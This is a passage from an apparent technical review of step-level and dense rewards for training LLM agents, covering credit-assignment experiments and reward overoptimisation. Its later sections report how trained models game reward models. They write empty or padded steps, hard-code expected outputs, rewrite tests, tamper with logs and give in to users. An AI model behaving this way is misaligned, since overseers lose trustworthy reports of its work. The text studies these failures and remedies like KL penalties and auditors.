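The rewards add up to ln(4.0/0.5) = 2.08, however many useless pages the agent opens. But a search often helps only once the agent opens one of the results, so TRACE credits each call with a weighted average of its own δ and those of the next two calls. With the weights used in the experiments (1, 0.8 and 0.64, divided by their sum), the search gets a credit of +0.64. The irrelevant page gets +0.61 because it happened to come just before the right one. TRACE also adds part of the outcome advantage to the last few calls. It then multiplies the whole step credit by 0.2 and adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage.

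Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that required evidence from several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per episode. They then tested the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the live web. These are the scores in percent:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
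|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4B, average of all four | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30B, average of all four | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

Outcome rewards alone account for 80% of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 that Tao and colleagues emphasise. Step credit adds about five or six points. That gain is still substantial and appears with both models and on all four benchmarks, although the results have no error bars. The larger model did better after 160 training steps with TRACE than after 200 with outcome rewards.

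The gain depends on the settings. As Tao and colleagues increased the weight of the step credit, the 4B model's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 33.6% to 35.6% and then fell to 31.1%. Crediting calls with progress too far in the future reduced the score to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO. The invented episode shows why, since a longer look-ahead gives more credit to pages that had nothing to do with the answer. They trained the model only once at each setting.

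TRACE is good evidence that step-level credit can help in long episodes, but it uses the correct answer, an advantage that a learned reward model lacks. It also needs that answer to be short. A bug can have many correct patches, so the probability of one particular patch may be a poor measure of progress. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that code agents would probably need a different signal.

### The same reward can work differently with another algorithm

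*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compares agents that received rewards from the environment at different frequencies. The agents were Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on text games, household tasks and software repairs. They trained faster with rewards at every turn than with sparse rewards, but final performance and stability depended heavily on whether the training algorithm was PPO, GRPO or RLOO. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers have to tune dense rewards for each algorithm.

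A result with one algorithm may therefore not hold for another. iStar did improve all three outcome-only algorithms that Liu and colleagues combined it with, but they tested each combination in only one training run.

Wang and Ammanabrolu also found that a tight limit on tool calls, and not just sparse rewards, can keep an agent's success rate low. With a limit of 10 calls, reinforcement learning left an 8-billion-parameter coding agent at 3% success. With 40 calls and a longer context, training raised its success rate from 4% to 22%. Rewarding each step more accurately won't help much if the agent doesn't have enough steps to finish a repair.

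### When even credit beats step-level credit

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. They trained Qwen3-14B on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, which involve reading and changing a database. Their graded final reward measures how much of the database ends up correct. (They call this reward dense, although the agent gets it only once.)

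For each comparison, the untrained agent attempted each of eight tasks six times. Zhou and colleagues then trained separate copies of the agent on these 48 episodes, using different rewards or distributing the credit differently. Sharing the episodes avoids a common problem in reinforcement learning experiments, where a better agent also collects better data. The copies can share episodes only for the first policy update, so each received just one update.

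The standard version gives every turn the episode's full advantage. The concentrated version divides that advantage among the turns in proportion to the database progress each one made, and a control gives the same concentrated credit to randomly chosen turns. For example, suppose an episode has an advantage of +0.5 and all its progress happened at the last of six turns. The standard version gives +0.5 to all six turns. The concentrated version gives +0.5 to the last turn and zero to the rest, while the control might give the +0.5 to turn 2.

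The table shows the share of required changes that the agents made correctly on new tasks, averaged over five batches of training episodes:

| Final reward | Turns that receive credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.522 |
| Success or failure | All | 0.484 |
| Graded | All | 0.563 |
| Graded, rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | All | 0.560 |
| Graded | Turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
| Graded | Random turns (four batches) | 0.513 |

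The graded reward beat the pass-or-fail reward by 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.149. Almost all of this gain remained when the reward had only three levels. The graded reward probably did better because more groups provided a signal. On average, the attempts in 90% of groups had different graded rewards, compared with 65% for pass-or-fail rewards.

Concentrating the credit on progress turns eliminated the gain. The share of tasks the agent solved completely also fell, from 40.3% with even credit to 34.0%, below the untrained agent's 36.7%. Concentrating the credit on random turns did no worse. In the four batches with both versions, the random version scored 0.014 higher, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to +0.10.

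### Why concentrated credit might fail

Zhou and colleagues attribute these results to how much of the necessary work receives credit. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and then enter the exchange. Successful episodes typically need five to eight such calls, but only the last one changes the database, and in 98% of episodes all measurable progress fell on a single turn. Concentrating credit on that turn therefore reinforces one necessary call and ignores the others. Crediting a random turn may be no worse, because that turn is often another necessary call.

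Any verifier that checks only the environment's state has this problem, because lookups don't change the state. BFCL's program checks the state after every turn but still detects only about two of the five or six necessary calls. In a software repair, a test suite run at the end detects only one.

In a simulated game with known necessary steps, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of those steps that the verifier could score. Concentrating credit worked better than spreading it evenly only when the verifier could score at least about 81% of them. With a real model, Qwen3-8B, concentrating credit never worked better, even when they supplied correct labels for the steps the verifier couldn't score. The 81% threshold therefore has no support outside the simulation.

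Experiments on BFCL provide better evidence that concentrating credit does harm. Over eight batches with Qwen3-8B, concentrated credit lowered task success by 3.6 percentage points compared with even credit, and credit on random turns lowered it by 3.4. In the same comparison with ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model trained to use tools, concentrated credit was worse in 29 of 32 batches, by an average of 4.8 points.

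They also used 20 of these batches to vary the number of turns that received credit while keeping each episode's total credit constant:

| Turns that receive credit | Success compared with equal shares for all turns |
|---|---|
| One turn with progress | −4.8 points |
| About three turns that the checker can score | −1.7 points |
| About three random turns | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 points |

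The last three differences are small enough to be noise, but giving all the credit to one turn clearly hurt performance. The standard method, which gives each turn the full advantage instead of a share, scored 3.3 points higher than equal shares, so the size of the credit matters as well as its distribution.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, crediting each turn with all the progress from that point on, so that earlier lookups shared the credit for the final change. With Qwen3-8B on BFCL, this version scored highest, although its lead over equal shares was within the margin of error. The experiments are therefore evidence against crediting each step only with its own visible progress, but much weaker evidence against step rewards in general.

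### What the coverage experiments leave open

The main limitation is that each agent had only one policy update. The pass-or-fail reward made the agent worse in four of five batches, yet Tao and colleagues' GRPO agents improved from 7.2% to 30.0% with mostly pass-or-fail rewards. The harm Zhou and colleagues found therefore probably came from making a single update from 48 episodes. Concentrated credit might also do better or worse over hundreds of updates.

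The τ²-Bench results are also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues re-evaluated the same four trained agents, their scores changed by −0.04 to +0.16. Testing all versions in the same session removes some of this noise, but not the noise from each version sampling its own actions. The confidence interval for the difference between random and progress turns is wide enough to include a useful benefit from choosing the right turns. The BFCL experiments are more precise, but all the models in these comparisons have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

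Most importantly for reward models, the main comparison includes no learned step scorer. A good scorer would give credit for finding the right order, which a comparison of database states can't do, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a learned score could help here. But their results show how a bad scorer could fail by giving most of the credit to a few conspicuous steps.

This may also explain why iStar and TRACE worked. Both add step credit to the outcome advantage instead of replacing it, so steps the score misses still get credit when the episode succeeds.

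### Running the alternatives for real

If restoring the environment is cheap enough, a developer can test a step by trying something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this for coding agents. They select up to four steps in each finished episode, favouring edits and steps where the agent was uncertain. For each one, they restore the project to its earlier state, have the agent choose a different action, and let it continue to the end. The selected step then gets the advantage

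R(original episode) − R(alternative episode)

The selected step gets +1 if the original repair passes the tests and the alternative fails, and 0 if both pass or both fail. All other steps keep their usual group-relative advantage.

If the agent made the trial edit at step 14 of the repair, with a 0.50 chance of success, and the alternative is to browse, with a 0.10 chance, the difference averages +0.40. But a single comparison gives +1 in 45% of cases, −1 in 5% and 0 in the other 50%. The estimate is noisy, though it has no systematic error from a reward model. It is also informative when all eight original attempts in a group fail, provided that one of the alternatives succeeds.

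Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 3,500 software tasks. They compared their method with outcome-only GRPO and with a reward model from SWE-TRACE that scores how orderly a completed episode was. SWE-TRACE is unrelated to TRACE. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. An H100-hour is one hour on one H100 processor.

| Training method | Issues solved | H100-hours |
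|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.4% | 188 |
| GRPO, trained for longer | 36.7% | 321 |
| GRPO with SWE-TRACE's reward model | 39.1% | 233 |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 41.7% | 321 |

The most informative comparison is at 321 hours, where extra outcome-only training gained 0.3 points and spending the same time on alternatives gained 5.3. On two other sets of software issues, the gains over the shorter GRPO run were 4.8 and 4.7 points.

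The reward model added fewer points than the replays but took less time. It added 2.7 points in 45 extra hours, or 0.06 points per hour, compared with 0.04 for the replays. The 45 hours include running the reward model but not building it, and nobody tested whether it would stay more efficient with more training. Using both methods raised the success rate to 44.9%, which suggests that they provide different information.

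Li and colleagues checked whether the benefit came just from finding better episodes. In a smaller test with 48 H100-hours per run, GRPO solved 33.3% of issues. Training on the alternative episode whenever it did better than the original raised this to 34.4%. Keeping the original and using the alternative only to judge the selected step reached 36.2%.

The method's advantage over GRPO depends on fast replays. In single runs with the same 48-hour limit, it solved 36.2% of issues at the normal replay speed, 34.8% when replays took twice as long and 33.2% when they took four times as long, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. The method also requires an environment that behaves the same way after it is restored, so Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that had passed a consistency check. Where actions can't be undone, a learned score would still be usable if the developer could get labels for it.

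### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-level reward models among the unsuccessful experiments in its paper on the reasoning model R1. It said that in general reasoning, it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also said that a model trained against a learned score will learn to exploit it, and that retraining the reward model takes extra resources and adds complexity. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking answers and guiding a search.

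Defining a step is much easier for agents, because each tool call ends with an output from the environment. iStar, TRACE and Counterfactual Rollout Replay also avoid judging whether a step is correct. The objection about exploitation still applies to learned scores. iStar reduces the resources needed for retraining, but the agent can still find errors in the score.

### Where learned dense rewards have helped

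iStar provides the best evidence that a learned step reward beats outcome rewards, but it was tested on online shopping and small puzzles, where episodes are much shorter than a typical software repair. In longer episodes, the gains came from other kinds of feedback: known answers in TRACE, real continuations in Counterfactual Rollout Replay, and a prompted judge in Contextual Early Reward. SWE-RM's learned score also improved a coding agent, but it scores finished episodes rather than individual steps. None of these experiments shows that a learned reward for individual steps improves the training of agents on 40-step repairs.

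iStar's agents also started with success rates of 14% and 22%, well above the 5% at which dense rewards should be most valuable. An agent that almost always fails provides little data for learning a score. At 5%, 10,000 episodes contain only 500 successes, and just 34% of iStar's groups would contain both a success and a failure to compare. Zhou and colleagues found no difference between ways of distributing credit for a Llama model that succeeded on 2% of τ²-Bench tasks. Their methods only redistribute the final reward, so a learned score might have done better, but nobody has shown that it would. For such an agent, demonstrations, easier tasks or a higher step limit may be a better place to start.

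A learned score needs a good verifier because it inherits the verifier's mistakes, but a good verifier also makes other methods possible. If the verifier can grade partial success, a graded final reward may bring much of the benefit without an additional model. If the developer can also restore the environment easily, running real continuations avoids the reward model's errors. Learned step rewards are most attractive where the result is hard to check and the environment can't be restored, but SOTOPIA, the closest test of that situation, showed the smallest gains.

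As a control, Zhou and colleagues recommend training again with the same step credits assigned to randomly chosen steps. If the agent improves just as much, the gain didn't come from crediting the right steps and must have another cause, such as larger updates. The main experiments with iStar and TRACE don't include this control, so they show that adding step rewards helped, but not how much of the gain came from crediting the right steps.

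## What goes wrong when an agent is optimised against the score?

An agent's score can keep rising while the agent gets worse at its task. Choudhury saw this in ALFWorld, the text game with household objects, when he trained an agent using scores from a reward model that had learned from 10,000 episodes. The agent's success rate started falling after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while its average score on validation data kept rising.

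Overoptimisation occurs when, beyond some point, further optimisation of a score lowers the true result. The related term reward hacking means behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the developer meant to reward. Choudhury gives two causes. The policy can drift too far from the episodes in the reward model's training data, and the reward model can generalise badly because it learned from too few episodes.

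### Why optimisation finds the errors

A score can be high because the action is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and optimisation favours both. Suppose eight candidate actions all have a true value of 0.30, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the eight scores will be about 0.44 on average. With 32 candidates, it will be about 0.51. Adding candidates raises the chosen action's expected score, but its true value is still 0.30.

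If the candidates also differ in true value, selection does help, though less than the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. When X is also normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. The true reward still rises with the score, so this kind of noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but doesn't make it harmful.

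The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. For example, if repair agents that ran more tests succeeded more often, a reward model trained on their episodes might give a high score to the tenth run of the same test, even though almost no agent in the data had run one test that many times.

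A rare scoring error can do little harm until optimisation makes it common. Suppose one in 1,000 actions the agent proposes is a useless command that leaves a 0.05 chance of success but scores 0.95, while every other action leaves a 0.30 chance and scores 0.30. A random test set of 500 proposed actions has a 61% chance of not containing the useless command. If the agent runs the highest-scoring of eight candidates at each step, it would run the useless command at 0.8% of steps. With 32 candidates, that rises to 3.2%.

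Training can make the useless command far more common. Choudhury's training objective is the expected score minus a KL penalty with weight β. The policy that maximises it multiplies each action's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the useless command's probability rises from 0.1% to 40%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 99.8%, and the expected chance of success falls from 0.30 to about 0.05.

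### How far selection and training move the policy

The KL divergence between a new policy π and the original policy π₀ is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y of the new policy, and its unit is the nat. Best-of-n selection can't make any output more than n times as likely as before, and its divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the original policy's outputs that score below a given output. Under the original policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs gives the formula above. Ties between scores make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper limit. The limit is 1.20 nats for n = 8, 2.50 for n = 32 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so even large increases in n add little divergence.

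Training has no built-in limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, because each update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Choosing an action at every step also moves an agent further from its original policy than choosing among finished episodes. The divergence adds up over the steps, so re-ranking eight candidates at each of 40 steps can shift the distribution of episodes by up to 48 nats, compared with 1.20 nats for picking the best of eight complete episodes. A reward model that selects finished episodes well may therefore fail in a step-by-step search. This may partly explain why Xi and colleagues' small WebShop agent did worse when they widened a beam search guided by an outcome reward model.

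Selection can go wrong without any training. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues cite work in which one model repeatedly generated outputs for another to score. The scores kept rising while the outputs' true quality fell.

The KL divergence is only a rough guide to how strongly a method optimises against the score. A policy's wording can change a great deal without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can completely alter its behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar change in true reward, and advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

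### Where the true reward peaks

Measuring overoptimisation precisely would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" score they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

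Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Both α and β depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

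The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n selection, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β) and R* = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*

In an invented example of best-of-n selection with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 0.63 when d = 1.25 (1.56 nats), which corresponds to about 12 candidates. The gain falls to 0.58 with 32 candidates and to zero with about 1,400, when the selected response is no better than a random one. In general, the gain reaches zero at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-n selection and at e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

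Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000. But the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a lower β. More training data generally improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the original but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

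They also use the formula to predict the effect of training a new reward model on fresh data k times during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same, the final gain rises by βd ln k. They didn't test this, but Choudhury's results point in the same direction. The success rate levelled off in each of his three rounds, and training with an updated reward model raised it again until the last round.

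These curves describe single responses to text prompts, and the gold score is another model's output, not a ground-truth measure of quality. An agent's success rate could peak at a very different point.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. A policy with a divergence of at most K, based on M comparisons between responses, can gain no more than

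σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because the data covers a limited number of responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt, and the best of m normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Once the policy can find the best response in the data, more divergence can't help.

Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 5.3 nats. With 100,000, it stops at 7.6 nats, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, and the greatest possible gain is only 20% higher. In practice, this differs from Gao and colleagues' work because the right amount of optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the data instead of being fixed by the method. The theorem predicts only a plateau. The decline happens when the reward model also gives wrong scores to responses unlike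 those in its data.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, Aouad and colleagues found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results are strong evidence that returns to more data diminish steeply, but they hardly distinguish the proposed √(ln M) formula from a plain logarithm for this model. For the two larger models, the proposed formula fit better than the plain logarithm.

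A developer couldn't locate these peaks without the gold scores. The experiments also only selected or reweighted responses that the original policy had written. Training can lead to responses that the original policy would almost never produce, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing that case to future work.

### Scores near 1, accuracy near zero

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration with step-level scores in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They used group-relative training, and the only reward came from one of two published step-level reward models. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's model is designed to find the first error, so the reward was its lowest step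 score.

| Reward model | Score during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong reasoning |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | A single empty sentence |

The sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no mistake, so a model that checks for mistakes has no basis for giving it a lower score.

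To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the policy got better at mathematics, since its accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. Some of it may come from features that rephrasing preserves, such as the structure of a solution.

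An ordinary robustness test would have missed this, since the average score of a larger Skywork model changed by just 0.02 when Tiwari and colleagues rephrased existing solutions. Changing the content gave more worrying results. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Skywork model's average score by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's model. Deleting the question altogether lowered Skywork's average by 0.20 and Qwen's by 0.07, so both models could give a solution a high score without seeing the question.

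They also attacked the reward models by using the models' internal calculations to search for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well on the small Skywork model, only slightly on the larger one, and not at all on Qwen's. Yet the policy trained against Qwen's model reached a perfect score fastest, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that a score is safe to train on.

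The experiment is close to a worst case. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve hardly any of them, so it had little chance of earning high scores through correct solutions. An agent that already completes 65% of its tasks can raise its score without exploiting errors in the scoring. The results show that a policy can learn to exploit large errors in a step-level score through ordinary training, but not how often this would happen with a more capable policy, easier tasks or an outcome reward added to the score.

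### Too many steps, or too few

An agent can also earn rewards for correct steps that contribute nothing. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given text. When the answer was right, a reward model checked each sentence of the reasoning against the text and gave it +1 if the text supported it and −1 if not. Under these rewards, the models wrote sentences that were correct but added no information.

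Nie and colleagues therefore penalised correct sentences that kept returning to the same earlier point. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing this penalty lowered the average answer score from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of answers that the text supported from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a separate penalty for repeated phrases lowered them more, to 54.7 and 74.1%. The penalties helped even though the model received step rewards only after a correct answer, so that condition alone doesn't stop a model from padding its reasoning. But the tests cover only models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved tools.

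Padding the output to raise the score is an old problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on step scores produced nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps. When training adds up the scores of later steps, a few high scores can make up for wrong steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that keeps writing "thinking" steps without solving the problem.

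In *Stop Summation* (2025), which introduced PURE, training with summed step scores collapsed after 25 training steps, even when the reward also included checks against known answers. PURE instead credits each step with the lowest future score, which kept training stable for more than 200 training steps. But at about training step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the score rose. The same thing eventually happened in every run that used step scores alone.

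Averaging the step scores doesn't solve the problem. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step averages 0.75, and adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this inflation in a run where the reward was 40% average step score and 60% a verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps and the reward rose together throughout training. With a different way of using step scores, the model instead wrote its whole solution as a single step. In a third case, the model failed to solve the assigned problem, added another problem with a correct solution, and received the full reward.

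How an agent exploits the score depends partly on how the developer combines the step scores. A developer who changes the combination rule to stop padding should also check for answers that are too short.

### What carries over to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written reasoning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that researchers have studied step-level reward models mostly in mathematics, and that those trained for one domain often fail to generalise to other tasks or environments.

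Choudhury's ALFWorld run is direct evidence that an agent can overoptimise a learned step score. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the agent began to exploit one model, but all the scores kept rising. Using the score to choose among 16 candidate actions at each step added 10.4 points to the success rate after the first round of training but only 2.9 points after the third. Choudhury attributes the smaller gain partly to overoptimisation, but an agent that already wins 88% of its games also has less room to improve.

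He reports that the success rate fell but doesn't describe what the agent did to earn its higher scores. The other failures in agents don't fill this gap. The coding agent whose training collapsed under one of Shum and colleagues' early reward models was learning from scores for finished episodes. The forms that overoptimisation would take in a repair agent are therefore mostly inferences from mathematics:

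| Seen in written reasoning | Possible equivalent in a software repair |
|---|---|
| Correct sentences that add nothing | Rereading files, or rerunning a test that already passes |
| An empty but faultless answer | Browsing the code without ever editing it |
| Elaborate wrong reasoning | Confident progress notes about a wrong diagnosis |
| Adding another problem that is already solved | Fixing an easy, unrelated bug |
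| Putting everything into one step | One long command that does many things at once |

Repeated checking is the problem with the most evidence from agents. Kumar and Arunachalam's presentation agent ended up doing nothing but reviewing its empty deck. But its reward included a fixed bonus for every successful action, so the case doesn't show that a learned step score would cause endless checking. A score could have the same effect if it tends to rise with episode length, as the scores from Yao and colleagues' judge did.

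Avoiding risky steps may do more harm, because a repair agent can't succeed without editing. Suppose a reward model scores each step for correctness and gives 0.95 for reading a file. An edit scores 0.90 if it looks right, which happens 60% of the time, and 0.10 if it looks wrong. The repair takes two edits, and the reward is the lowest step score. An agent that makes both edits gets 0.90 with probability 0.36 and 0.10 otherwise, which averages about 0.39. An agent that only reads files gets 0.95, even though it never fixes a bug.

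A score that predicts success should avoid this problem, since the chance of success falls towards zero as the agent uses up its steps without making an edit. But the reward model can learn this only from episodes in which an agent read files until it ran out of steps. If the agent that generated the training data always tried an edit by step 20, the data contains no such episodes, and the score for an agent still reading files at step 35 is an extrapolation.

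The environment makes some forms of cheating harder for an agent than for a model that only writes text. A repair agent can claim in its notes that the crash is gone, but the output of its script will show whether it is. A reward model should be harder to fool if it gives more weight to such output than to the agent's own comments. However, the agent chooses which commands to run and can write the script that prints the output. Wang and colleagues describe a more serious form of cheating, in which agents change the evidence by rewriting tests or tampering with logs. If the agent had access to the tests, this would defeat a test suite as well as a learned score.

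An experiment would settle much of this. A developer could train a coding agent against a fixed step-level reward model until well after the agent's success rate had peaked, running the test suite only to measure that rate. Counting edits, repeated commands and unsupported claims during training would show which behaviours become more common as the gap between the score and the success rate widens.

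## What limits the damage, and can one score be both gate and reward?

Most remedies for overoptimisation either keep the agent close to its starting policy or make the score harder to exploit. Neither removes every error, so a developer also needs to compare the score with real results.

### Holding the policy back

A KL penalty reduces the agent's reward as its policy moves away from an earlier one. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, training still raised the probability of the useless command (score 0.95, chance of success 0.05) to 40%. Keeping that probability below 1% requires a β of about 0.28. But a stronger penalty also limits improvements, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves. At step 14 of the date repair, training on accurate scores raises the probability of the useful trial edit from 25% to 95% with β = 0.1, but only to 58% with β = 0.28.

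Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several remedies on the same tasks. The tasks call for single responses rather than agents' episodes. In one, the model should keep a correct answer when the user disagrees. In another, it has to write code, and it can cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with rates in percent:

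| Training | Gives in to the user | Helpfulness | Cheats on code | Solves held-out code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| No protection | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

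On the coding task, unprotected training gained 5.5 points on held-out tests. Adding the KL penalty cut that gain by 2.3 points, and the model still cheated 43.7% of the time. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like stopping training early. The comparison has no error bars, and the last row is Beigi and colleagues' own method.

### Several scores, or a newer one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. In the example of eight equally good candidates, the highest score was about 0.14 too high. Averaging four models with independent errors halves that error to 0.07. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models only reduces the error to about 0.11, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.10.

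Reward models trained on similar data tend to overrate the same actions, as Choudhury's seem to have done in ALFWorld. The model still cheated on 40.6% of the coding problems with the ensemble in the table. Taking the lowest score instead of the average is more cautious, but it doesn't help if every reward model makes the same mistake.

Refitting corrects the score with labels from the current policy's episodes, as Choudhury does between rounds. Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model once, on responses from a model that had learned to exploit it. This reduced cheating more than the KL penalty or the ensemble did, but only to 32.3%.

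Refitting can correct an error only if the error appears in the new episodes and the verifier labels those episodes correctly. If the repair agent has learned to pass by tampering with the tests, those episodes count as successes, and refitting raises the score for tampering. Wang and colleagues describe a related danger in repeated refitting, where the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

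### Training a detector against a cheater

Beigi and colleagues' method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, searches for exploits before the main training begins. One language model, the Hacker, learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. Both keep training, so the Auditor learns from new exploits as the Hacker finds them. The developer then freezes the Auditor and trains the real policy on

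reward = score × A^γ

The Auditor's estimate A averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine responses and 0.21 for 500 exploitative ones, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85. The reward model's scores alone barely separated the two groups, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

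The method had the best results in the table, but the policy still cheated on 18.4% of coding problems, almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. An Auditor works poorly on exploits unlike those it was trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on one kind of exploit and tested it on another, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 if either kind was cheating on code. The developer also needs access to the reward model's activations, which rules out most models available only through an API.

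The Auditor's accuracy is hard to judge from the published figures. In the test of how strongly it reduces rewards, it misclassified at most 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. It must therefore have ranked at least 85% (0.932 × 0.914) of pairs of one genuine and one exploiting response correctly, which is equivalent to an AUC of at least 0.85. But Beigi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.82 elsewhere, so the two figures must come from different sets of responses. The lower one may be closer to what a developer should expect.

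### What a stress test can't certify

Developers can also look for exploits in a score before using it. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) edited correct math solutions until the answers were wrong, then checked whether reward models scored them higher. They sorted the edits by type and size into a grid of 25 cells and kept the strongest exploit in each, to find different kinds of weakness rather than variations of one.

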